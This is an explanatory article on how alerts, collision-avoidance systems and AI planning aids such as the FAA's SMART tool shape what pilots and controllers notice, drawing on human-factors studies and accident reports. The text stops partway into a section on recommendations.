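# How AI decision aids change what pilots and air traffic controllers notice in critical situations

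## What pilots and controllers must notice, and where decision aids help

Decision aids in aviation are systems that gather or interpret information for a pilot or air traffic controller, recommend an action, or carry one out. They include alarms that sound when an aircraft flies too close to the ground and software that forecasts the next day's traffic over a country. The pilots and controllers who use these aids, called operators, remain responsible for the outcome.

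Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined decision aids since the 1970s. Airlines and control centres install them because they prevent accidents. The aids also change where operators look, what other evidence they check, and how ready they are for an aid failure. An aid failure is any case in which the aid misses a problem, gives wrong advice, acts wrongly or stops working.

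### Two aircraft on crossing tracks

Two airliners, for example, are in level cruise at 35,000 feet, one flying east and one flying north, both at 480 knots, or eight nautical miles a minute. The eastbound aircraft is 40 miles from the point where their tracks cross, and the northbound one is 44 miles from it. On the controller's radar screen they are two small symbols almost 60 miles apart, each labelled with its callsign, altitude and speed, and the screen may show a dozen other aircraft. In most en route airspace under radar control, the controller must keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. If neither aircraft changes course, speed or altitude, they will break the five-mile minimum in just under five minutes and pass 2.8 miles apart about twenty seconds later.

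A conflict is a predicted loss of the required minimum distance between aircraft. Early on, a small turn is enough to resolve it. If the controller immediately turns the northbound aircraft ten degrees left, it passes behind the other with eight miles between them. Three minutes later, the aircraft are still 26 miles apart and the screen may not look alarming, but the same turn now leaves barely five miles between them. After another minute, it leaves four. These figures exclude the time taken by the radio call and the turn itself, so the real margins are smaller. This is a critical situation, meaning one in which harm follows unless someone notices a problem and acts within a short time.

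To notice the conflict, the controller needs what is usually called situation awareness. The engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels, in a definition from the late 1980s that most of the field still uses. The first is perception, in which the controller reads 35,000 feet on both labels. The second is comprehension, in which the controller realises that two aircraft at the same altitude on crossing tracks may need the same airspace. The third is projection, in which the controller works out that they will get there at nearly the same time.

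Each level can fail even when the one below it succeeds. A controller who misreads one altitude has failed to perceive. Another may read both labels correctly but wrongly believe that a colleague has already told one of the crews to climb, which is a failure of comprehension. A third may understand the geometry but misjudge the wind, and wrongly expect the eastbound aircraft to have passed already. Much the same levels apply to pilots. A pilot on final approach sees the airspeed falling, understands that the automatic throttle is not maintaining it, and predicts that the wing will stall before the aircraft reaches the runway. Researchers test the levels separately, for example by freezing a simulation and questioning the operator about it.

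### Where people look

Perception depends on where the eyes go, and nobody can watch everything at once. In the early 2000s the psychologist Christopher Wickens and colleagues proposed a model of how pilots spread their gaze. Its name, SEEV, comes from its four terms: salience, effort, expectancy and value. For each area A of a display or a view, the model gives a score:

P(A) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

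P(A) is the tendency to look at area A. The capital letters stand for properties of the area, and the small letters are weights for how strongly each property affects where a person looks. Some versions multiply expectancy by value instead of adding them, but the basic idea is the same.

Salience (S) is how much something stands out. On a radar screen, a label that flashes red is very salient, and an altitude readout that drops from 350 to 349 is barely salient. In a cockpit, a red light with a chime is salient, but a change in the autopilot's mode appears as a few green letters at the top of a display, and crews often miss it.

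Effort (EF) carries a minus sign because people look less at things that take more effort to see. For a controller, that effort may be glancing at the far corner of a large screen or making two clicks to open a flight-plan window. For a pilot, it may be looking up at the overhead panel or pressing several keys to reach a page in the flight management computer.

Expectancy (EX) is how often the operator expects to find something new in a place. A controller looks more often at a stream of arrivals merging towards an airport, which changes every few seconds, than at a lone aircraft crossing the sector at a steady altitude, which hardly changes. Similarly, a pilot flying by hand looks at the attitude indicator every second or two and at the fuel gauge every few minutes.

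Value (V) is how serious the consequences would be if a pilot or controller missed the information. Two aircraft converging at the same altitude matter more to a controller than one about to leave the sector, and altitude matters more to a pilot than cabin temperature during an approach in cloud.

The terms can offset each other, as in this invented example, where each property is rated from 0 to 3 and every weight is one. A busy merging area in the middle of the screen might score 1 for salience, 0 for effort, 3 for expectancy and 3 for value, a total of 7. The two converging airliners, in a quiet corner, might score 1, 2, 1 and 3, a total of 1 − 2 + 1 + 3 = 3. If gaze follows the scores and these are the only two places to look, the corner gets 30 per cent of it, although missing something there would be just as serious. If an aid then makes the two labels flash, raising their salience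 to 3, the corner's score rises to 5 and its share to about 42 per cent.

An ideal operator would scan according to expectancy (where new information is likely to appear) and value (how much it matters). Real operators are also influenced by salience and effort, which have nothing to do with what they need to know. A good display partly corrects for this by making important information conspicuous and easy to reach. But a decision aid can also change expectancy and value. For example, a controller who has come to rely on flashing labels has less reason to expect new information in areas where nothing flashes.

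### Four stages an aid can take over

Aids differ in how much of the job they do. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Wickens proposed a scheme of four stages that roughly match the steps a person takes in processing information, and most later research has adopted it. An aid can work at one or several of these stages.

| Stage | What the aid does | An aviation example | What the operator still does |
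|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Collects, filters and displays data | Radar tracking software, which merges the returns of several radars into one labelled symbol per aircraft | Finds what matters and works out what it means |
| Analysing information | Combines data into a diagnosis or a prediction | Short-term conflict alert, which warns a controller that two aircraft will come too close | Checks the prediction and chooses a remedy |
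| Selecting an action | Recommends or decides what to do | The collision avoidance system TCAS II, which issues a command to climb or descend | Flies the manoeuvre |
| Carrying out the action | Executes it | An autopilot that flies the TCAS II manoeuvre itself, as on some Airbus aircraft | Supervises, and takes over if something goes wrong |

An aid's degree of automation rises as it reaches later stages and does more at each one. A higher degree tends to help while the aid works and to hurt when it fails.

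### Conflict alerts on the ground and collision avoidance in the air

Two of the aids in the table are designed for situations like that of the crossing airliners. Short-term conflict alert, called Conflict Alert in the United States, is software in the control centre. Each time the radar picture updates, it uses the latest positions, speeds and climb rates to extend every track forward in a straight line, typically for up to about two minutes, and compares the predicted distances between aircraft with a threshold. When a pair's predicted distance falls below the threshold, their labels flash or change colour, and some centres also play a sound.

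In the example, an alert that warns when aircraft are predicted to come within five miles of each other in the next two minutes would start about two minutes and 53 seconds in, some ten seconds before the gentle ten-degree turn stops being enough. By the time the controller has assessed the conflict and given an instruction, and the crew has answered, the aircraft will need a sharper turn or a change of altitude. Controllers and engineers therefore treat the alert as a safety net for conflicts that planning has missed. For planning, many centres have a conflict probe, which uses flight plans and wind forecasts to predict conflicts up to about 20 minutes ahead.

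Controllers know that the alert is limited by its assumption that aircraft will continue in a straight line. An aircraft climbing towards another will set it off even when the crew has instructions to level off a safe 1,000 feet below. The alert also gives no warning that an aircraft is about to turn into another's path until the turn begins.

TCAS II, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system, works without ground equipment. International rules require it on airliners with more than 19 passenger seats. Its computer interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second. It calculates each aircraft's distance from the delay of the reply and reads its altitude from the content. It then divides distance by closing speed to estimate the time left before the aircraft meet. Two aircraft six miles apart and closing at ten miles a minute have 36 seconds. At cruising altitude,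 a first warning ("Traffic, traffic") comes at about 48 seconds so that the crew can start looking for the other aircraft. At about 35 seconds, the system issues a resolution advisory, which orders the crew to climb or descend, or to limit a climb or descent. The two aircraft coordinate by data link so that one climbs while the other descends.

Short-term conflict alert protects the separation minimum, while TCAS II protects against collision. The airliners in the example could therefore pass 2.8 miles apart, a serious failure of control, without TCAS II ordering either crew to climb or descend.

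The aids can also leave an operator with contradictory instructions. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 converged at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was working two positions, and technicians had taken the visual conflict alert out of service for maintenance. According to the German accident investigators, the controller noticed the problem and told the Tupolev to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, the aircraft's collision avoidance systems (TCAS) instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. Under current international procedures, pilots follow a TCAS advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. Once a crew reports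 an advisory, the controller stops giving that aircraft instructions that would change its path until the crew reports that the encounter is over.

### SMART, an aid for planners

Conflict alert and TCAS II deal with the last minutes before aircraft meet. Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), the tool that brought AI to the front of the American debate in 2026, works further ahead, by hours or days according to *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs the country's air traffic control, began using SMART on 21 September for flights at Reagan National, Washington Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports. *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026) reports that it uses some 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing,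 to predict where demand will exceed capacity and which flights could take another route before congestion builds. Before the launch, officials had spoken of forecasts up to six months ahead and of a first trial in en route airspace at 24,000 feet and above, according to *FAA’s AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* (Daleo).

SMART does not separate aircraft, though news reports have made this slightly unclear. Shepardson (2026) writes in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* that it identifies "potential conflicts before they occur", but also reports the Transportation Department's assurance that the system takes no part in actively managing aircraft in flight. In terms of the four stages, SMART acquires and analyses information and suggests actions, while people choose which actions to take and carry them out.

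FAA specialists in Washington review the AI tool's output and send scheduling recommendations to the agency's command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. Ryan (2026) explains in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that the command centre passes them to the facilities concerned, where local managers decide whether to act on them, and that controllers remain responsible for separation. It was less clear at the launch who would make that decision. Klawans (2026), in *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control*, quoted the New York Times as saying that controllers themselves could heed or ignore the recommendations. It matters which account is right, because a controller who doubts a reroute that a manager has already accepted has to argue with a superior, which is much harder than ignoring a recommendation on a screen.

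The government has presented the tool as both modest and important. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called it essentially "dumb AI" and said that controllers would always control the airspace, while FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told Reuters that it was "going to be transformational". Shepardson's report includes both remarks and says that the contract with the company Air Space Intelligence is worth $875 million over 12 years. On 10 November the FAA extended SMART to the airspace of all 22 US en route centres. It said that the tool had by then helped to reroute 180 flights, saving an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is fewer than four flights a day over seven weeks. The figures are the agency's own, and they measure delay and fuel, not whether the people reviewing the recommendations would catch a bad one.

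The critics have mostly asked for evidence. In a letter of 9 October published by Representative Ocasio-Cortez (2026), more than two dozen lawmakers wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation and knew of no effort to train staff. They had heard that some frontline workers learned of the launch only days beforehand or not at all. They cited research on automation bias, in which people rely on an aid's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence themselves. They sensibly asked how SMART performs in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage; how much weight staff should give its recommendations; whether controllers can override a recommendation that local leadership has accepted; and whether anyone records the overrides.

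Johnsson (2026) reports in *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool* that House Democrats also asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditing arm, to review how the FAA had assessed the risks. Others doubt that SMART addresses air traffic control's larger problems at all, according to Rose (2026) in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*. The FAA's reassurances had a mixed effect. On 2 October, Graham (2026) reported in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* that Representative Don Beyer said a conversation with Bedford had eased some worries. A week later, Beyer joined the call for a pause.

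The critics' strongest point is the pace of the expansion. In a mid-September speech, Duffy promised "a slow roll into the airspace" (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy*). The lawmakers understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any wider use, but the national expansion came on day 50. The FAA did not address their questions about testing and training in its announcement.

On 24 November a group of 24 House Democrats wrote again. They objected to the "sudden expansion of a largely untested system" (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*) and cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who voiced safety concerns. They asked for the validation data and an account of the safeguards against an outage, both by 30 November. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would answer them directly. The letter also mentioned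 the nationwide ground stop of 13 November, three days after the expansion, when a telecommunications failure halted departures for nearly five hours. Ryan (2026), in *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*, reports that the FAA has ruled out SMART as a cause because the platform does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

That separation limits how much SMART can affect a controller's attention in a critical situation. Planners have time to check its recommendations. If they missed a bad forecast, the controller would face more aircraft in the sector than planned, or a reroute that leads into a thunderstorm. The controller would then have more to watch, and no alert explaining why.

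### Rule-based and learned aids

It is not clear from the public record how much SMART relies on machine learning, which matters to anyone who has to judge its advice. The lawmakers' questions in October included which AI models it uses and how the FAA had validated them.

In a rule-based aid, engineers write down every step. Short-term conflict alert, for example, extends each aircraft's track in a straight line, compares the distances between aircraft, and warns when a distance falls below a threshold. In a learned aid, engineers choose a type of model and a large collection of past examples, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. A predictor trained on years of radar tracks might learn that flights out of a certain airport usually level off for a while during the climb. It could then give fewer false warnings than a straight-line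 projection. Greater accuracy on ordinary traffic is the main reason to want a learned aid.

A controller who knows that the alert extends each aircraft's path in a straight line knows to distrust it when an aircraft is about to turn or level off. A learned predictor tends to go wrong in situations where its training examples were few or misleading, perhaps an unusual detour around a closed airport, but the controller has no list of those situations. The predictor may also give different answers for two situations that look alike on the screen. When engineers retrain the model, controllers' experience with the old version may no longer apply.

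The reasons behind a learned model's advice are also hard to reconstruct. After a false alert from a rule-based conflict detector, an engineer can check the aircraft positions, projected paths and alert threshold to find the step that caused the error. Investigators can reproduce a learned model's output if they have kept the inputs and the exact version, but the calculation involves thousands or millions of numbers, none of which stands for a reason that a controller would recognise. An operator with half a minute to decide has even less chance of working out why the model gave its advice.

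The contrast between the two kinds of system is easy to exaggerate. Flight management systems run on written rules, but there are so many that the autopilot still surprises experienced crews. Few pilots could recite the logic of TCAS II. Its designated successor, ACAS X, falls between the two kinds. Engineers built a probabilistic model of how aircraft move, and a computer worked out the best advice for each of a vast number of possible encounters and stored the results in a table. Engineers did not write the entries by hand, but they can inspect each one, and the entries do not change between flights.

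Most experiments on how aids affect pilots and controllers used rule-based aids, or simulated ones whose errors the experimenters had scripted. Their findings about people should largely apply to learned aids too. People can look at only so much at once, whatever computes the warning, and a long run of correct outputs from either kind of aid makes them less likely to expect an error. The findings are a weaker guide where participants could learn when the aid was likely to fail. Someone who knows an aid's weak spots can check those closely and the rest lightly. If nobody has mapped the weak spots of a learned aid, the operator has to check everything equally closely, and a controller with a dozen aircraft on the screen does not have time to do that.

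## How alerts and highlighting direct attention

A controller with a dozen aircraft on the screen has 66 pairs to keep apart, too many to check one by one. An alert or a highlighted label narrows these to one or two. This helps prevent an accident only if the software calculates that the danger to a pair exceeds a threshold, the display changes, and the controller sees or hears the change, understands it and responds in time.

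### Setting the threshold

Engineers and psychologists describe alerts with signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar in the 1950s. Under this theory, every encounter between two aircraft has one of four outcomes. If a conflict is coming, an alert is a hit and silence is a miss. If the encounter is harmless, an alert is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection.

Suppose the software gives each encounter a danger score, which rises as the predicted distance between the aircraft shrinks. Real conflicts mostly score high and harmless encounters mostly score low. The two groups overlap, because radar positions are slightly off and aircraft do not always continue as the software assumes. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, a single number, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), measures how well the software tells the groups apart:

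d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The sensitivity of an alert, d′, is z(H) − z(F). H is the hit rate, the share of real conflicts that set off the alert, and F is the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless encounters that set it off. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The sensitivity is therefore the distance, in standard deviations, between the peaks of the bell curves for real conflicts and harmless encounters. Software that guesses has a d′ of zero. Software that flags 99 per cent of conflicts and 2 per cent of harmless encounters has a d′ of 2.33 − (−2.05), or 4.38, which is very good.

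The threshold is the score at which the alert goes off. Lowering it catches more conflicts but also produces more false alarms. It doesn't change d′, which measures how well the system distinguishes conflicts from safe situations. Raising d′ requires better information. For example, if the software had data on when a climbing crew had been told to level off, it could avoid false alerts about that aircraft without missing more conflicts involving others.

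### Why most alerts can be false

Even very good software produces mostly false alarms when real conflicts are rare. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one encounter in 1,000 is a real conflict and that the software has the hit and false-alarm rates just given. Out of 1,000 encounters, it will almost certainly flag the real conflict, but it will also flag about 20 of the 999 harmless ones (2 per cent). Only one alert in 21, or about 5 per cent, is then real.

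A higher threshold improves that share, but the software then misses more real conflicts. The table compares two thresholds for the same software, with the same d′, over 100,000 encounters that include 100 real conflicts.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 99 | 90 |
| Misses | 1 | 10 |
| False alarms | 1,998 | 100 |
| Correct rejections | 97,902 | 99,800 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 5% | 47% |

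With the high threshold, controllers get about 1,900 fewer false alarms, but the system misses nine more conflicts. The high threshold is better only if a missed conflict does less harm than about 210 false alarms, and designers of safety nets usually decide that it does more.

Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, tested a cockpit traffic alert that gave four false alarms for every miss. With that setting, people judged traffic more accurately and did better at a second task they performed at the same time. Alerts that were prone to misses appeared to hurt performance.

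In some situations, though, designers have chosen to withhold alerts. TCAS II gives no climb or descend commands below 900 feet above the ground when an aircraft is descending, or below 1,100 feet when it is climbing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026) describes these limits as a compromise to reduce nuisance alerts.

### Whether false alerts make controllers ignore true ones

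People who find that nineteen out of twenty alerts are false will probably stop responding to them, or at least respond more slowly. Researchers call this the cry wolf effect. They have found it in hospitals and among people monitoring machinery, and some have partly blamed it for aircraft collisions.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for a cry wolf effect in the records of working en route controllers. They used the radar tracks around 495 conflict alerts to determine whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed its path and how long that took. Forty-five per cent of the alerts were false, with rates ranging from 28 per cent at one centre to 58 per cent at another. If false alerts had made controllers less responsive, those at the centres with more false alerts should have missed more true ones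 or reacted to them later.

Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the unanswered ones were true. Often a controller had already turned an aircraft before the alert began. This makes sense if controllers use an alert as a prompt to look at two aircraft, then judge from their tracks whether to act. Because real conflicts are rare, many alerts will be false, which would be much more worrying for someone who had only the alert to go on.

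An alert can also be correct but useless. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control*, collected alerts from en route centres, approach control and towers. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report on an accident near Washington, summarises their findings on 607 conflict alerts. Around airports, controllers did not respond to 44 per cent of the alerts, in many cases because the problem had already gone away. When they did act, 67 per cent of the time they had done so before the alert. Together these two groups make up about four in five alerts. This is probably why the NTSB puts nuisance alerts at 81 to 87 per cent of the total, while Wickens and colleagues counted 45 per cent as false.

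I would be cautious about generalising from the reassuring result, however. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), a conference paper on almost the same data, gives the number of centres as five, which is few for a comparison between centres. None had a false-alert rate near 90 per cent.

*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) examines all 315 short-term conflict alerts that a control system in West Africa produced in upper airspace between January and November 2023. Three experienced controllers classed 313 of them as false. In 229 cases there was only one aircraft, but the software treated it as two about to collide because radar and the aircraft's own position broadcasts had put it in slightly different places. In another 29 cases there was no aircraft.

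Of 26 controllers who answered a survey, 19 said they analysed such an alert before acknowledging it, and seven said they simply suppressed it. Ten thought the false alerts had reduced their situation awareness. No incident followed in those 11 months, perhaps because the controllers also had a more accurate conflict probe. But only two alerts in that period were valid, so there was almost no chance to see how the seven would respond to a true one. The survey answers suggest that controllers stop looking when the false-alert rate is high enough, and that this threshold is above the rates Wickens and colleagues studied.

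Wickens and colleagues distinguished between compliance, which means acting when an alert goes off, and reliance, which means leaving traffic alone while the alert is silent. They also found that when the geometry of a conflict was hard to picture, controllers relied on the alert more and complied with it less. Controllers most needed the alert's help with conflicts that were hard to check for themselves. The researchers saw no need for substantial changes to the alert's algorithms, but suggested adapting the system to help with these difficult cases.

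### What highlighting does to unmarked aircraft

False alerts reduce compliance, meaning that pilots and controllers become less likely to act on an alert. An accurate aid creates a problem of reliance, because they start to treat the absence of an alert as proof that nothing is wrong.

*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues, 2025) measured this in a simulated air traffic control task with 192 participants and two automated aids. Highlighting marked conflicts and near misses but left participants to resolve the conflicts by hand. Automatic resolution resolved the conflicts for them. Each participant worked with one of four combinations, and the automation failed once. The table compares the other three groups with participants who had only automatic resolution.

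| Aids provided | What failed | Detection of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic resolution | Automatic resolution | Baseline |
| Both | Automatic resolution only | 23.6 seconds faster, miss rate 0.08 lower |
| Both | Both | Miss rate 0.15 higher |
| Highlighting | Highlighting | Miss rate 0.42 higher |

When automatic resolution failed but highlighting still marked the label of the neglected conflict, participants found the conflict 23.6 seconds sooner than people who had no highlighting. In the crossing example, each airliner covers more than three miles in that time.

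When highlighting failed on its own, the share of participants who missed the conflict was 42 percentage points higher than in the comparison group, even though neither group's screen marked the conflict. Participants with highlighting had previously seen only harmless pairs of aircraft left unmarked, whereas the comparison group had never had highlighting and so had no reason to treat an unmarked pair as safe.

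It is understandable that people check only the highlighted aircraft. In SEEV terms, their expectancy for unmarked aircraft has fallen, and searching those aircraft takes a lot of effort. If highlighting picks out two of the 66 pairs on a screen, checking the other 64 at two seconds each takes more than two minutes. The highlighting in this experiment marked near misses as well as conflicts, so it covered nearly everything a careful person would have wanted to check. Until the aid failed, checking the remaining pairs would have turned up nothing, so the participants who missed the conflict were following a policy that had worked every time.

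The group that lost both aids at once did less badly than the group that lost highlighting alone, possibly because of workload. People with only highlighting had to resolve every marked conflict by hand and may have had little time left for unmarked traffic. People who also had automatic resolution had more time to check the rest of the traffic.

The experiment put each person through a single failure in a simulator, so it cannot show how often working controllers would make the same mistake. The en route controllers in the study by Wickens and colleagues regularly acted before their alert went off, so they were still checking traffic that had not been flagged. But their alert was wrong nearly half the time, which gave them much more reason to keep looking than controllers whose highlighting is almost never wrong.

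### Alerts that people do not see

So far the alert has at least reached the operator. Often it does not, even when it is on the screen and working.

A controller sits about 70 centimetres from a large radar screen. At that distance, sharp vision extends only about two and a half centimetres from the point of gaze, so most alerts first appear in peripheral vision. Conflict alerts have relied mainly on colour, even though people see movement well in peripheral vision and many colours badly.

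*Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications* (Imbert, Hodgetts and colleagues, 2014) compared five ways of marking an aircraft. The 30 participants were specialists from the French civil aviation research centre, mostly engineers but including five controllers. Each person steered one aircraft around a route by entering commands in its label. Occasionally another aircraft, well outside the comfortable field of view, showed a notification, and the participant had to click on it as quickly as possible. Each session had 40 notifications, eight of each design.

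Two of the five designs were already in operational use. One was a word in static orange-red text, for lower-level warnings. The other was the word "ALRT", which blinked on for 0.8 seconds and off for 0.2. Controllers had used it for short-term conflict alerts since 1999. The third design, from a European research programme, added four yellow chevrons that moved outwards from the label and back once a second. In the fourth, the background darkened, the aircraft that needed attention vibrated and the others faded. In the fifth, circles started around the aircraft the participant was steering and shrank onto the one that needed attention.

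Participants noticed the three designs with movement faster than those that used colour, even when the colour blinked. They missed some of the colour notifications but none of the moving ones. The darkened screen and the shrinking circles disrupted the steering task, but the chevrons did not.

The operational conflict alert was among the weaker designs in this experiment. The test also favoured detection in one respect, because participants knew that notifications were coming and received one every few minutes at most, whereas a controller may work for hours without a conflict alert that matters. However, the experiment tested visual notifications, and many control rooms add a sound.

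People will still miss some alerts even if the alerts' movement is improved, because they can look straight at a warning without taking it in. This is a form of inattentional blindness, in which people miss a visible object because their attention is on something else. It is more likely when the task is demanding, when working memory is full and when the object is unexpected.

Li, Li and Lyu (2025), in *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware*, used an eye tracker to distinguish three ways a person can fail to detect a warning, based on the three levels of situation awareness. The person either never looked at the warning, looked at it but showed no sign of having registered it, or registered it but misunderstood it. The participants were 26 postgraduate students with basic training in the task, who were not required to have experience as controllers.

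*Vigilant Air Traffic Control* (Li and Li, 2024), an earlier paper on what appears to be the same experiment, gives more of the numbers. Participants watched a 50-minute recording of simulated traffic, kept track of take-offs and landings, and wrote down any of eight kinds of warning. Each participant was shown 189 warnings, for ten seconds each. The analysis covered 108 warnings that participants never looked at, 109 that they looked at but did not write down, and 95 that they wrote down wrongly. In almost two thirds of these failures, the participant had looked at the warning. A more conspicuous display could have helped with the warnings that participants never looked at, but would have done little for the others.

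The middle group, students who looked at a warning but wrote nothing, is the hardest to interpret. They may have been unaware of the warning, or they may have understood it but been too busy to write. The researchers treat a missing record as a sign that the student was unaware, which is reasonable but not certain.

When warnings followed one another continuously, the study's participants became less aware of them but better at judging what they implied. Repetition may well make each warning less noticeable while giving people practice in interpreting it. If so, controllers in a busy control room would experience both effects.

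The wider aim of both papers is software that recognises a missed warning from the operator's eye movements, so that a display could respond. In the earlier paper, the best model classified 74 per cent of cases correctly. It was nearly perfect on warnings that nobody had looked at, which is unsurprising because one of its inputs was whether the person had looked. Models were less accurate at distinguishing correct readings from misreadings, because in both cases the person looks steadily at the warning.

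### Alarms that pilots do not hear

Designers often add a sound to an alert because people can hear it without looking in a particular direction. But a person concentrating hard on a visual task can still fail to hear it, which is called inattentional deafness.

Frédéric Dehais and colleagues demonstrated this in 2014 with 28 general aviation pilots in a flight simulator. Each pilot flew two landings, and an alarm sounded during both. Every pilot noticed the alarm during the landing that was otherwise uneventful. In the other landing, the alarm sounded while the pilot was struggling with windshear, a sudden change in the wind that can push an aircraft towards the ground. Eleven of the 28 did not report the alarm or react to it properly.

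Accident investigators had tended to assume that pilots in this position heard the alarm and chose to disregard it. The experiment gives reason to question that, since the same pilots noticed the same kind of alarm when they had less to do. The order of the landings seemed to matter too. Only three of the pilots who flew the uneventful landing first missed the alarm in the windshear, perhaps because having recently heard it made them readier to hear it again.

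Alarms are hard to design because they often go off when the crew is busiest. A louder sound may not get the crew's attention, and it would add to the cockpit noise when pilots are already trying to talk to each other.

### The 2025 collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. A conflict alert had been active in the control tower for 26 seconds. The NTSB blamed the accident chiefly on a helicopter route that ran very close to a runway's approach path, on the failure to review that route, and on a system that depended too heavily on pilots seeing and avoiding each other. Although the alert was not central to its findings, the NTSB's final report is still the most detailed public account of what can happen between an alert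 and a response.

One controller was handling both aeroplane and helicopter traffic at the airport that night. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet. The instructor pilot replied almost immediately that it was in sight and asked for visual separation. The controller agreed, which made the crew responsible for keeping clear of the jet by eye. Several aircraft approaching from the south were visible as points of light at the time, and the NTSB concluded that the instructor had probably identified the wrong one.

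When the conflict alert started, a tone sounded in the tower, the letters "CA" flashed beside both aircraft on the radar display, and their callsigns appeared in a list. The controller was talking with another helicopter, waited for its reply, and called the Army crew about six seconds after the alert began. That was quick compared with the results of Crutchfield and colleagues (2021), cited by the NTSB, who found that expert tower controllers took between 14 and 204 seconds on average to detect various abnormal events. It is less clear how much the alert contributed, because the controller remembered noticing the conflict while scanning the traffic.

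About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight, and three seconds later told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter pressed the microphone switch for 0.8 seconds during that instruction, and the crew did not hear the words "pass behind". The instructor again reported an aircraft in sight and asked for visual separation, and the controller again approved it. The controller was talking to another airliner when the helicopter and the jet collided.

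Under FAA procedures, when two aircraft are dangerously close, the controller should tell the pilot where the other aircraft is and, if possible, give a turn, climb or descent that ends with the word "immediately". The NTSB concluded that such a call to either crew could have allowed them to avoid the collision. It also offered a convincing explanation of why the controller asked a question instead. Asking a question takes less thought than working out a position and a manoeuvre, and the controller was already overloaded. Visual separation had also worked many times before, so the controller expected the helicopter to keep clear. The controller had seen that the aircraft were too close, but the alert did not change the controller's belief that the helicopter crew could see the jet and would avoid it.

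The alert gave the controller little reason to doubt that belief. Three algorithms could trigger it, one for aircraft converging in straight lines, one for manoeuvring aircraft and one for aircraft already close together. All three produced the same tone and flashing letters, so the controller had to work out how serious each alert was. Five alerts occurred in the 18 minutes before the accident. Controllers at the tower said that alerts were common, often concerned aircraft moving apart, and could continue after a controller had dealt with the problem. The assistant controller heard the final alert while writing notes about helicopters, and the supervisor did not remember it.

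The NTSB warned that so many nuisance alerts may desensitise controllers. Wilson (2026) listed the same concern in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the agency's board on controller performance. The concern is reasonable in general, but a response within six seconds is poor evidence for it here. The agency recommended that the FAA make alerts differ according to the severity of the conflict, and expects this to improve reaction times. In this case, a better response could have helped more than a faster one. An unmistakable signal that a collision was imminent might have prompted the controller to order a turn, although one accident cannot establish that.

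No alert in either cockpit made up for the shortcomings of the tower's alert. The helicopter crew carried tablets with an application that could have warned them 48 seconds before the collision. But Army pilots did not usually watch their tablets on these low-level routes, and the helicopter's noise would have drowned out the tablets' sound, which could not be sent to the pilots' helmets. The jet's TCAS gave a traffic advisory but no command to climb or descend, because the jet was below the minimum altitude for those commands. The jet's crew saw the helicopter about one second before impact.

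The NTSB also simulated the encounter with a version of ACAS X, the successor to TCAS II, modified to give commands at lower altitudes. In the simulation, the jet's crew received a command to manoeuvre, and the risk of collision fell by more than 90 per cent. The lower altitude limit would apply to every landing, including those with harmless traffic nearby, so designers would have to find out how often it made crews abandon a landing unnecessarily.

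## How recommendations change the search for evidence

A conflict alert draws a controller's attention to two aircraft but leaves the controller to decide whether and how to respond. A recommendation also supplies an answer, such as "climb to 37,000 feet" or "shut down the left engine". An operator can act on it without looking at anything else. This saves time when the advice is right, but it also skips the check that could show the advice is wrong.

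### From advice to action

Suppose a message in a twin-engined airliner reports a fire in the left engine. The pilots now have a hypothesis before they have looked at a gauge, and they only have to test it. Without the message, they would have had to form one from the evidence, perhaps a rising temperature, a vibration and a smell of smoke.

Checking whether an engine is on fire should take a few seconds, because a real fire usually has other signs. But the pilots may skip the check. They may also see a normal temperature and decide that the gauge is faulty, or look at the gauge without registering what it shows. In all these cases, they shut down a healthy engine.

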